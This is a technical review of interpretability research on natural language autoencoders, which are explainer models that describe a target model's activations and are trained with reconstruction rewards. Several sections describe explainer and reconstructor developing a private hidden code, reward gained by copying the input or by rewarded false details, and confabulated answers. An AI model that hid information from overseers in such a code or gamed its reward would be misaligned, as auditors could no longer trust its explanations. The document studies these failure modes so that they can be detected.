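Llama-3.1-8B, the target model, described its own features and activations better than Llama-3.1-70B did, although the 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters. Li and colleagues argue that an explainer interprets the target's vectors more easily when its own activations are similar. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, supports their account because it did about as well as the target itself. The explainer therefore doesn't have to be the same model, only a very similar one. Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as the target but from a different family,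 did much worse on full activations.

They also tested the account more directly. The 70B model uses longer vectors than the 8B model, so they needed a projection, a matrix that converts one into the other. At first the matrix had random values and training had to adjust it along with everything else. In a second version, they fitted the matrix beforehand on web text, choosing the projection Π that minimises

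‖h₇₀ − Π h₈‖

where h₇₀ and h₈ are the two models' activations for the same text. After this preparation, a vector from the 8B model resembled what the 70B model would have computed itself.

This removed much of the 70B model's disadvantage. On held-out features, its simulator score no longer differed significantly from the 8B model's, and its judge score was only two points lower. On full activations, its score rose from 12.6 to 33.8, still about 17 points behind. The remaining gap may exist because one matrix can't fully translate between the two models. A better translation might let the 70B model catch up with or overtake the 8B model, but the 70B model was not ahead on any of the four measures.

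In Pan and colleagues' test with the famous scientists, the explainer's accuracy rose from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 88% with 3 billion and 92% with 8 billion. Their explainer is always a copy of the target, so both models grew together, and the result doesn't show whether a larger explainer would do better on the same target. Together, the two experiments suggest choosing an explainer that closely matches the target, even when a larger model is available. The larger model can still write the labels, because it only has to read text to do so.

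A close match also reduces the number of labels needed. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score and 89% of its final score on full activations. Qwen3-8B reached 35% and 46% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

### What feature descriptions teach

Training nearly doubled the judge score on held-out features, from 40.1 to 76.0. On full activations the score rose only from 43.3 to 50.6, and both Qwen3-8B and the 70B model scored below the untrained 8B model. The comparison slightly favors the untrained model, because Li and colleagues injected each vector at five strengths and counted the best of the five explanations. Even so, the explainer seems to have learned mostly about features from the feature descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding feature descriptions to their training mixture but left them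 out after mixed results.

The trained explainer's descriptions also scored slightly higher with the simulator than the Neuronpedia labels did, at 45.6 against 43.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. An explainer trained on thousands of descriptions can learn the general relation between vectors and words without reproducing the mistakes in individual labels, but it would presumably still reproduce mistakes that all the labels share.

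Li and colleagues also produced labels without having a model write them, by changing something in a target model and recording what happened. In one task, the target completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". They replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. The explainer received the inserted activation and learned to predict the outcome. Qwen3-8B predicted the complete outcome correctly in 64% of cases when it explained itself, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for an untrained Qwen3-8B.

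In another task, the explainer predicted whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the target's answer. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 83% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 58%. The explainer reads the question and the hint as text, so the task tests a model's knowledge of its own behaviour more than its ability to read activations.

These labels come closest to describing what the target computes, because each one records the effect of an intervention. But each label describes only one effect of one change, so an explainer trained on them learns to predict the results of that type of experiment and doesn't learn to point out anything nobody thought to test.

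### A mixture as a warm start for reinforcement learning

The explainers described so far were trained only with supervised learning. In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev used two of these kinds of label as a warm start for reinforcement learning. The explainer first learned from about 50,000 examples, some from LatentQA and some requiring it to predict the tokens around an activation. It then went through 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with four candidate texts for each activation. The warm-start data contained answers and fragments of text, but no general descriptions.

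After reinforcement learning, the explainer mostly guessed at the text just before the activation, though at full stops it often wrote something closer to a summary of the sentence. Chalnev thinks the reward encourages this guessing. The reconstructor is a fine-tuned copy of the target, so a text that resembles the original prompt will put it into a similar internal state.

Chalnev also suspects that the starting labels determine which habit the reward strengthens. If the explainer starts out writing descriptions, the reconstructor learns to work from descriptions, and both models continue that way. The same happens if the explainer starts out guessing the text. Chalnev plans to keep the supervised tasks running during reinforcement learning.

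Anthropic's results fit this idea. Its explainers started from summaries, and their explanations sometimes quote the input verbatim but aren't mostly quotation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used far larger models, and their inputs were too long to copy whole into an explanation. The contrast between the two projects is therefore only weak evidence about the labels.

The explainer did not learn to report the result of a calculation from either part of Chalnev's mixture. Chalnev tested it on activations taken just after the equals sign in 50 problems with two-digit answers, and it never gave the correct answer. It usually wrote a common number such as 5 or 10. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, recovered the first digit of the answer every time, so the activations contained at least that digit.

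The choice of training text also matters. Because Chalnev had trained the explainer only on English, its descriptions were barely better than guessing for identifying a text's language (51% accuracy against 50%). Adding multilingual text raised the accuracy to 79%.

### Anthropic's comparison of starting points

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared PastLens with NLA training as preparation for answering questions. They took explainers for Claude Opus 4.6 from four points in NLA training, including the end of the warm start on summaries, and trained PastLens models on between 16,000 and 3 million sequences. They then fine-tuned all of these, and an unprepared copy of Opus 4.6, in the same way on the LatentQA data. They tested the resulting models on question-answering versions of the evaluations they had used for the NLAs.

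Every explainer that had NLA training first did better than the copy that had none. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the warm-start checkpoint sometimes beat the later ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no reason for this. Noise may explain some of it, since rewording a question moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Reinforcement learning also rewards an explainer for describing as much of an activation as possible in a few snippets, which may not prepare it well to answer one specific question.

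PastLens was often competitive with NLA training, and it is simpler and cheaper. Its clearest failure was on the CoT Hints evaluation (CoT means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). The PastLens models trained on 2 and 3 million sequences ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens, apparently because the fine-tuning on questions was too weak to override the behavior learned in PastLens training. More PastLens data can therefore make an explainer worse at answering questions, at least when the question data is this limited.

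All of the question-answering explainers also confabulated confidently. One of them, asked about a response to a request for ways around electronic locks, invented a reason to do with memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such errors harder to spot than those of an NLA, because the explainer can build a plausible story around the question. For example, an explainer asked whether the user is Russian may just be guessing, whereas no question prompts an NLA to mention that the user seems to be Russian.

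They conclude that NLA training is not currently the most practical way to prepare a question-answering explainer. The experiment doesn't show which labels make the best warm start for an NLA, because none of the PastLens models were later trained with reinforcement learning for reconstruction.

The sources suit different purposes:

| Label | Who or what supplies it | What the explainer learns | When it suits |
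| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the passage | A labelling model that reads the text | To write open-ended prose about the context | As a warm start for an NLA, when the reader doesn't know what to ask |
| Answer about a planted instruction | A capable model that also writes the instruction | To answer questions about goals, personas and facts in the prompt | When an auditor has specific questions |
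| Answer to a yes/no question | Existing annotated datasets | To judge properties such as sentiment or truth | As an addition to other question data |
| Preceding tokens | The text itself | To turn a vector into nearby words | As cheap preparation, followed by enough training on the real task |
| Description of a feature | A larger model that reads highly activating passages | To name what a single direction responds to | For describing new features when many others already have descriptions |
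| Outcome of an intervention | An experiment on the target | To predict the effect of one type of change | When the claim concerns what the target computes |
| Planted-instruction answers mixed with token prediction | A capable model and the text | To answer questions and guess the surrounding text | For a small NLA experiment without new labels, if guesses about the context are acceptable |

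## Fine-tuning on the labels, then reinforcement learning

To train on the labels, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert each activation into the explainer's prompt in place of the placeholder token, which is between two tags. The prompt describes the explainer as a meticulous AI researcher.

### Scaling the activation

Embeddings and late-layer activations usually have very different lengths, so the activation needs rescaling. The software divides the activation h by its own length ‖h‖, also called its norm, and multiplies the result by a constant α:

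x = α · h / ‖h‖

The vector x then replaces the placeholder. Since every x has the same length, the explainer receives only the direction of an activation. Its explanations can't include anything that the target model encodes only in the activation's length.

As a rule of thumb, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set α to about the 75th percentile of the activation norms at the chosen layer, measured over a large corpus. In the open models, this is much larger than the norm of a typical token embedding. They haven't studied closely why a large value works, but they suspect that it lets the vector pass almost unchanged through the explainer's early layers to the deeper ones, whose weights are suited to activations of this type.

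Simple geometry makes this plausible. Each layer normalises its input before computing what to add to the running vector, so the size of the addition doesn't grow with α. Suppose an early layer adds a vector of length 5 at a right angle to the activation. An activation of length 1 would turn by 79 degrees, but one of length 100 would turn by only 3 degrees.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based the rule on tests of several values of α, which they ranked by how much better fine-tuning worked with correct labels than with shuffled ones. They found the explainer meaningfully sensitive to α, but didn't retune α for reinforcement learning. They tentatively recommend replacing the constant with a learned affine map, which gave a small improvement in informal tests.

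The vector is easy to scale incorrectly. *nla phi4 universal av v2*, the documentation of an explainer on Hugging Face, warns users to set the vector's norm to 150 rather than multiply the vector by 150. Multiplying makes the vector about 130 times too long, which implies the original activations have norms of around 130.

Some researchers add the vector to the explainer's internal state instead of replacing an embedding. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model that receives a vector and writes passages of text that strongly activate it. They let the placeholder pass through the first two layers as usual and then add the vector v to the placeholder's running vector r:

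r′ = r + ‖r‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added part always has the same length as r, so there is no constant to choose. The formula comes from Karvonen and colleagues' work on activation oracles. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, the Hugging Face user ceselder applies the same type of norm-matched addition to an NLA.

An explainer can also receive several vectors at once, each in its own slot. Bazzani and Mossing added a slot to their 28-layer version for a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. A small attention layer learns the weights. The extra slot helped the explainer identify when a book was written but made little difference on their other tests.

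### The reconstructor

The reconstructor is smaller than the explainer because it stops at the layer the activation came from. Among the released *NLA Models*, the explainer for Gemma-3-27B has 27 billion parameters and its reconstructor has 19 billion. For Llama-3.3-70B, the explainer has 71 billion and the reconstructor has 47 billion.

The reconstructor's prompt presents the explanation as a text and ends where a summary of that text would begin. The reconstructor doesn't write the summary. A model about to summarise a text should have gathered its main content at that position, and the software takes the internal state s of the last token and applies the affine map:

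ĥ = W s + b

The map is necessary because s is a different kind of vector from h. As Šekrst and Geld point out, s is the state of a model that has just read a fixed prompt containing a description. The activation h is the state of a model partway through the original passage. Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b to convert s into h. In ceselder's Gemma project, W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged, so the reconstructor's first predictions are its own internal states.

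The software also scales the prediction to length 1 before comparing it with the normalised activation, so the reconstructor, like the explainer, is judged only on direction.

The reconstructor usually predicts activations from only one layer, even when the explainer receives them from many. Bazzani and Mossing tried two ways of having it predict activations at five layers and found no clear benefit.

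### Dividing the documents

In their replication on three open models, Lek and colleagues took training text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They kept documents of at least 128 tokens, cut them off at 1,024 tokens and saved activations from ten positions in each. They used 25% of the documents to fine-tune the explainer, another 25% to fine-tune the reconstructor, and the remaining 50% for reinforcement learning. Every 1,000 documents therefore give 2,500 labeled training pairs for the explainer, 2,500 for the reconstructor, and 5,000 activations for reinforcement learning that need no labels.

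Keeping the groups separate makes the reward more trustworthy. If the reconstructor had already learned to match a passage's label with its activation, a few characteristic words might be enough for it to recall the activation. The explainer could then earn a high reward by repeating part of the label. With new documents, both models have to rely on what they learned about activations in general.

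Fine-tuning is fairly short. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, ran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B and went through the data once in each stage. Bazzani and Mossing set the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights, to 0.00001 for fine-tuning and half that for reinforcement learning.

After the warm start, the explainer writes coherent descriptions, and the reconstructor can turn descriptions into roughly correct vectors. The two were trained separately but on the same type of label, so the reconstructor can use the explainer's text from the first step of reinforcement learning.

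### The loss and the reward

Let p(z | h) be the probability that the explainer writes the explanation z when it receives the activation h, and let ĥ(z) be the vector that the reconstructor predicts from z. The two models share one loss, the average squared error over activations and over the explanations that the explainer samples for them:

L = E_h E_z ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor can reduce this loss by ordinary gradient descent. For the explainer, which affects the error only through its choice of words, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn the loss into a reward, the negative of the squared error:

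r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Since both vectors have length 1, the reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −2 for a prediction at a right angle to the activation. Increasing the average reward is the same as reducing the loss.

A single reward is hard to interpret, because some activations are easier to rebuild than others. A reward of −0.3 might be excellent for an activation in the middle of a complicated argument and poor for one at the end of a stock phrase. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which avoids this problem by comparing several explanations of the same activation.

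### One update with four candidates

Suppose the target model has read "Whisk the egg whites until they form stiff", and the explainer receives the activation at "stiff". It samples four candidate explanations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. The explanations and errors here are invented:

| | Candidate explanation | Squared error | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
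| A | Baking instructions; "egg whites until they form stiff" needs the noun "peaks" | 0.22 | −0.22 | +1.07 |
| B | Written instructions; the text ends with an adjective that needs a noun | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| C | Recipe for lemon meringue pie; "beat the cream until stiff" needs the noun "peaks" | 0.26 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| D | News report on egg prices; the sentence is complete | 0.42 | −0.42 | −1.60 |

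The advantage measures how much better a candidate did than the rest of its group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here the mean is −0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.075. Candidate A therefore has an advantage of 0.08/0.075, or about 1.07. The explainer's weights then move in the direction

Σ_i A_i ∇ log p(z_i | h)

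where ∇ log p(z_i | h) is the change in the weights that would make candidate i more probable. The update makes A considerably more probable, C somewhat more probable and D less probable, and it leaves B roughly as it was. GRPO also limits how far a single update can change the probabilities.

Everything in candidate B is true, but it scores lower than C, which mentions a lemon pie and cream that aren't in the text. C scores higher because it conveys that the text is a recipe and that "peaks" should come next. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole explanation, so the words "lemon" and "cream" become more probable along with the useful ones. Some of this undeserved credit should average out over many updates, because false details will also appear in low-scoring candidates. It won't average out if the false details help the reconstructor.

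The reconstructor trains on the same four candidate explanations in the same step, using ordinary regression to predict the true activation from each one. Gradients do not pass between the two models, and the reconstructor is treated as fixed while it is used to score the explainer.

A false detail could become useful in this step. If the explainer tends to write "lemon meringue pie" whenever an activation involves beaten egg whites, the reconstructor will learn that "lemon" signals beaten egg whites. The word then lowers the reconstruction error, so training rewards the explainer for keeping it, even though it is still false to a human reader.

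The reconstructor adapts to the way the explainer currently writes. Lek and colleagues measured this in Flow-NLA, their variant with a different reward. Between the start of reinforcement learning and update 200, the reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on explanations the explainer wrote at update 200, but by only 5.7 units on the explainer's original ones. The explainer also improved, since a reconstructor with frozen weights scored higher on the later explanations than on the original ones (0.466 against 0.332). Rising reconstruction scores can therefore come from better explanations, from a reconstructor that has learned to interpret them, or from both.

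Real runs repeat this step on a much larger scale. The small reproduction in *Exploring Generalization in NLAs* also samples four candidate explanations per activation. Bazzani and Mossing sampled eight for each of 256 activations in every update, for a total of 2,048 explanations per update and more than a million over 500 updates.

### What happens without a warm start

The advantages in the example are informative because the candidates differ in how much they reveal about the activation. An untrained explainer might instead produce four irrelevant texts with errors of 0.979, 0.980, 0.981 and 0.982. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation would turn these differences into advantages between −1.34 and +1.34, about as large as those in the table, so the explainer would be learning from noise.

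A run can still get past this stage by chance. If a meaningless string happens to appear slightly more often with recipes than with other texts, the reconstructor can learn the association, and the explainer then earns a reward for using the string more consistently. The two models can develop a private code this way. Since the code doesn't have to follow English grammar, it may fit more information into the same number of tokens.

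Something like this seems to have happened in the early runs that produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. These runs were succeeding on the training objective, but the garbled text led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to introduce the warm start.

### The penalty for drifting away

The warm start determines where reinforcement learning begins, but the explainer could still drift towards a private code later. The training objective therefore includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The explainer maximises

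E[r(h, z)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_warm)

where p_warm is a frozen copy of the explainer as it was after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing used β = 0.01. At each position in the explanation, the KL divergence is a sum over all possible next tokens w:

KL = Σ_w p(w) · log(p(w) / p_warm(w))

The penalty makes some changes much more expensive than others. Suppose the explainer after the warm start gives a sensible word a probability of 0.2, and reinforcement learning raises this to 0.5. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the divergence is

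0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22

If the word is instead gibberish with an original probability of 0.001, raising that to 0.5 gives a divergence of about 2.76, roughly twelve times as much. The explainer therefore incurs little penalty for choosing among words it might have written anyway, but writing nonsense is worthwhile only if it greatly improves reconstruction.

The penalty doesn't make explanations more truthful. If the labels taught the explainer to name a specific year when the activation only indicates a century, p_warm also names specific years, so naming the wrong year doesn't increase the penalty.

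Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the combination of the initialisation and the penalty with keeping explanations readable. Readable text could still hide a code, for example in the order of the points or the choice of synonyms. To check for this, they measured how much the FVE fell when they altered explanations of Opus 4.6's activations without changing their meaning. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the meaning of the explanations.

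Other changes lowered the FVE more. It fell substantially when a model rewrote the explanations to be coherent or condensed them into two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as evidence of a code, because both changes remove content. For instance, the coherent version leaves out claims that contradict each other. But the result suggests that the reconstructor gets information from contradictory claims, which a human reader would have to treat as errors.

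They expect that enough reinforcement learning would produce a hidden code, although they haven't seen this in their runs. An explainer could also earn the reward without explaining anything by copying out the input. In Bazzani and Mossing's standard version, the passages that match the input average only 2.8 tokens, but a version that received activations from twelve consecutive positions copied 11.2 tokens on average.

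A KL penalty isn't always necessary for fluent text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their model without one, adding only a small penalty for length. An independent language model assigned its passages slightly higher probability than the original texts. By the same measure, an NLA's explanations were far less fluent. The reward probably explains the difference. Their model is rewarded when the frozen target model, reading the new passage, produces an activation similar to the given vector. No reconstructor is trained alongside it, so it can't develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. However, the output is a set of example passages, and the reader has to work out what they have in common.

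### How far reconstruction improves

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' run on Gemma-3-27B, which is typical of their results, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The unexplained share of the variance therefore fell from 62% to 29%. Others have reported similar results at the end of training but higher starting points, including ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*:

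| Target model | Trained by | FVE after the warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | ceselder | 0.53 | about 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhang and Turner | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The starting points are not all comparable, because Zhang and Turner's 0.61 appears to be the reconstructor's score when it reads Claude's labels. A score based on the explainer's own text would probably be lower, as it was in AlexWortega's reproduction. If so, reinforcement learning improved the explanations by more than the table shows.

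Zhang and Turner attribute the gap between their final score of 0.70 and Anthropic's 0.75 to the amount of training data, since they used 20,000 documents and Anthropic used 100,000. The model card for Anthropic's explainer (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*) gives its score as 0.752. This was measured on the same mixture of chat and web text that the explainer was trained on, so it doesn't show how well the explainer does on other kinds of text.

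Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows as training continues. If going from 100 to 200 steps adds 0.05, the next 0.05 takes another 200 steps and the one after that another 400.

Reinforcement learning is the most compute-intensive stage because the explainer has to write every candidate token by token before the reconstructor can score it. This stage took 576 processor-hours for Gemma-3-27B. During fine-tuning, the labels already exist, so a model can process a whole label in one pass. The penalty adds more computation because it also requires the frozen copy's probabilities. Lek and colleagues used eight GH200 processors for each run on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Training both halves as LoRA adapters, as ceselder did for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, takes fewer computing resources.

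A higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean a more useful explainer. Of the three explainers for Claude models, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of five evaluations. The target models differ too much for this to be a fair comparison of the explainers, but the result shows that FVE alone isn't enough to rank them.

### What happens to the writing

The finished explainers for the Claude models keep the format of their training labels, including the short paragraphs with bold headings. Changing this format would do little to increase the reward, since the reconstructor can already decode it, and the KL penalty discourages such changes.

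The writing within this format gets steadily worse. One of Zhang and Turner's finished explainers received an activation from a passage about strength training that stopped partway through the word "exercise". It called the text "Exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing" and later misspelled "exercise" as "exerise". The four-word phrase lists related topics without saying how they are connected. That may be an efficient way to give the reconstructor information within the 150-token limit, but it is hard for people to read.

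Lek and colleagues had a language model count the defects in each explanation, such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and needless repetition. Late in training, the average explanation had between 0.71 and 1.00 more defects than after the warm start, depending on the target model. The KL penalty was active throughout, so it limits the decline in writing quality but doesn't prevent it.

Part of the decline may come from the logarithm in the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to the squared error because Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations with enormous norms. The errors on these activations were far larger than the rest, and the logarithm reduced their influence. The researchers later began scaling all activations to length 1 before computing the error, so the logarithm no longer serves its original purpose.

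In informal experiments without the logarithm, training converged more slowly, and scores on the chain-of-thought evaluation were slightly lower. But at the same FVE, the explanations scored substantially higher for writing quality and coherence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the logarithm gives more weight to small improvements in explanations that are already good. With the logarithm, reducing the error from 0.20 to 0.10 raises the reward as much as reducing it from 0.40 to 0.20, so training may favor small gains in accuracy even when they make the explanation less clear. For most readers, the plain squared error looks like the better choice.

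The content of explanations can also get worse while the reward is still rising. Bazzani and Mossing evaluated their explainers over 500 updates, and results on every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100. After that, the explainers kept improving at revealing a secret word and at detecting a concept that the researchers had added to the activations, but got worse at identifying the period of a book and at mentioning a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details like the period and the method contribute little to reconstruction, so other details gradually displace them. Someone training an explainer for a particular purpose should test it on that purpose during the run, and may want to stop well before the FVE levels off.

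## What happens when the labels are irrelevant or false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their labelling prompt would build biases into the explanations, but they didn't study which ones. In July 2026, Zhang and Turner deliberately corrupted the labels and checked how much of the damage remained after reinforcement learning. They reasoned that if the explanations depended entirely on Claude's guesses, one might as well use Claude instead of the explainer, while no dependence at all would be surprising and encouraging.

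Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code to train explainers for Qwen2.5-7B. They used 20,000 web documents instead of 100,000 and otherwise changed only the labels. A control run used normal labels. Reinforcement learning lasted 780 updates, and explanations were limited to 150 tokens.

The paper calls a claim plausible when it is true of the passage, such as the claim that a text about greyhounds is about dogs. It avoids the word "true" because readers might take it to mean true of the target model's computation, which could not be checked.

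### Irrelevant content

In the first experiment, every label ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line attributed to the Roman senator Cato the Elder. Zhang and Turner chose this opinion partly because nobody could argue that Qwen really holds it. After fine-tuning, the explainer added the sentence to every explanation. It stopped completely after fewer than 100 updates of reinforcement learning.

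The sentence about Carthage takes up about eleven tokens and is the same for every activation, so it gives the reconstructor no information about which activation to rebuild. If two candidate explanations are otherwise identical, but one ends with that sentence and the other uses those tokens to name the genre of the passage, the second earns the higher reward.

This mechanism depends on the length limit. Without one, the explainer could name the genre and still keep the sentence about Carthage, and the sentence would not affect the reward. The KL penalty would then preserve the sentence, because the frozen copy always writes it. In the actual run, the gain in reconstruction must have outweighed the penalty.

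The sentence was also easy to remove. Once the explainer has written the first few words, the rest is almost certain to follow, so training only has to change whether the explainer starts the sentence. Because the sentence came last, explanations that reached the 150-token limit too early would have left it out, and these may have been the first candidates without it.

In the second experiment, Zhang and Turner therefore asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions in a way that would be difficult to remove. In one label, Claude compared an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks" and described an article about supply chains as echoing the city's commercial skill. The label's last feature, about the word "the", didn't mention Carthage.

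This praise disappeared almost as quickly. Within 100 updates, only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and within 200 updates, only 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 explanations still mentioned Carthage, but neither praised it. One referred to a graduate's profile from Carthage College.

Zhang and Turner suspect the same mechanism. A comparison with Carthage uses more words than necessary to convey that a list needs another item, so an explainer with limited space does better without it. But they admit that many of Claude's comparisons were forced or nonsensical. A sentiment that affected only the choice between equally short words might last longer. Their count covered only explanations that mentioned Carthage, so it would miss a lingering tendency to use metaphors about trade.

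### False labels

For the third experiment, Claude had to identify the usual features and then write nonsense that was related to them but completely false. Even the description of the last words had to be false.

One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American textile pictures. It ended by explaining that the name refers to a cloth used for wrapping foods "such as flour or wheat". In its label, Claude placed the origin of arpilleras in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages, invented a list of four compulsory materials, and described "wheat" as the end of a digression about Japanese pottery, to be followed by "barley".

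These claims are false, but the label still gives a reader the subject of the passage and its last word. Claude almost always quoted the ending correctly, and some labels were partly true in other ways. For a passage about a thesaurus of Beethoven terms, Claude correctly described the genre as library documentation.

To measure plausibility, Zhang and Turner ran the explainers on 1,000 passages not used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 against the passage, skipping any it couldn't check.

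| | Normal labels | False labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainer's loss after fine-tuning | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| FVE after fine-tuning, from Claude's labels | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning, from the explainer's text | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after fine-tuning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the two explainers reconstruct activations about equally well, but one makes plausible claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. Someone who knew only the FVE could not tell which explainer had learned from false labels.

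Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with checks that can refute an explanation. They discuss an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers proposed that the model first represented "Texas". When they replaced that internal feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. A good reconstruction score does not rule out a false explanation, since the explainer trained on false labels also scored well.

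### The scores after fine-tuning

The FVE of 0.61 was measured on Claude's labels, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.3 to 0.4. In a later run by the same method, with normal labels, the comparable FVE, measured on the explainer's own text, was 0.35 after fine-tuning, which is within Anthropic's range. Reinforcement learning therefore roughly doubled the score in the control run. The same figure for the explainer trained on false labels is unknown, but it was probably below 0.33, because an explainer's text usually conveys less than the labels do after fine-tuning.

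Zhang and Turner were surprised that the explainer's loss was almost the same with false labels as with normal ones. If the loss is the usual average of −log p per token, the explainer gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−1.39), or 25%, with normal labels and 24% with false ones.

They have no explanation for this. Perhaps the predictable part of a label is mostly its format, stock phrases, general subject and final word, which the false labels largely share with the normal ones, and the rest is details that the explainer can't recover from the activation. If the activation doesn't determine where arpilleras come from, "Portuguese" is about as hard to predict as "Latin American".

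If this account is right, the warm start taught the explainer little about specific facts, even when the labels were accurate. The plausibility scores also suggest this. After fine-tuning on normal labels, only 21% of the explainer's claims were plausible, even though Claude could read each passage while writing its label. It would help to know how the same judge would score the labels. A run with labels shuffled between passages would also show how much of the loss depends on the activation.

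### What reinforcement learning did to plausibility

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the two explainers, mostly by making the better one worse. The share of plausible claims fell by more than 13 percentage points for the explainer trained with normal labels and rose unevenly, by about 0.6 points, for the one trained with false labels.

Both finished explainers gave fairly similar explanations of the strength-training passage that broke off at "exer". The one trained on normal labels described rehabilitation marketing and a combined exercise routine, which is partly right. The other described a book about designing exercise books for rehabilitation. Both correctly repeated "exer" and predicted that it would become "exercise". One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the first explanation only when forced to choose.

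The fall from 21% to 7.6% agrees with the replication by Lek and colleagues but conflicts with the roughly constant rate of false claims in Anthropic's explainers. The smaller target models or the much tighter length limit may explain the difference.

Part of the fall may also be due to worse writing. Explanations become more garbled during reinforcement learning, and the judge had to score nonsensical claims 0, so a phrase with the right subject but no clear meaning would count as implausible.

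The scoring also makes the false explanations look less informative than they are. A false claim that the word "wheat" ends a digression about Japanese pottery still gives the reconstructor the correct last word. Zhang and Turner told the judge to be lenient and award partial credit, but the average after fine-tuning on false labels was only 0.08%, so the judge can't have given much credit for correct quotations. A score of 0.7% therefore doesn't mean that only 0.7% of the information in the text was correct.

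### How false text can rebuild an activation

False explanations can, in principle, work exactly as well as true ones. Imagine a substitution σ that always replaces a topic with the same false one, so that dogs become bread and bread becomes tax law, and no two topics become the same thing. Suppose a reconstructor predicts the vector ĥ(z) from a true explanation z. A second reconstructor can undo the substitution first:

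ĥ′(z′) = ĥ(σ⁻¹(z′))

The model that reads the explanations predicts the same vector from the false explanation z′ = σ(z) as from the true one, so the error is unchanged and the reward can't favour the true version. The labels and the KL penalty normally favour it, but in this experiment both favoured false claims, because the frozen copy used in the KL penalty had also learned from false labels.

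The low score of 0.33 shows that Claude's inventions weren't such a consistent code. Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the high final score.

The researchers' first explanation is that a few correct elements, above all the final token, contain most of the necessary information. They cite earlier work in which deleting the paragraph about the final token ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs had little effect. They also trained an explainer on labels containing only the final-token paragraph. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 updates, close to the control's 0.70 after 780.

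Bazzani and Mossing's experiment on Qwen3-8B also suggests that recent words contain much of the information. They trained a reconstructor to predict activations from only the last twelve tokens of the text, without any explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents.

Twelve exact tokens contain far more information than one correct word. The last paragraph of a label also covers more than the final token. In the label about supply chains, for example, it mentions that a retail category has to follow. And once reinforcement learning begins, the explainer's text can contain anything that improves reconstruction. The last-paragraph run therefore shows that a high score doesn't require the first two paragraphs of the labels, but it doesn't show that the final token is enough.

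Zhang and Turner's second explanation is that the false claims vary with the passage in ways the reconstructor can learn. The prompt's instruction to write nonsense related to the real features made this likely. For a passage about arpilleras, a claim about Portuguese fishing villages is false, but it still suggests a traditional craft rather than, say, computer programming.

False claims in an explanation seem to help reconstruct the activation if they are related to the passage, though less than true claims do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but were noisy for individual passages.

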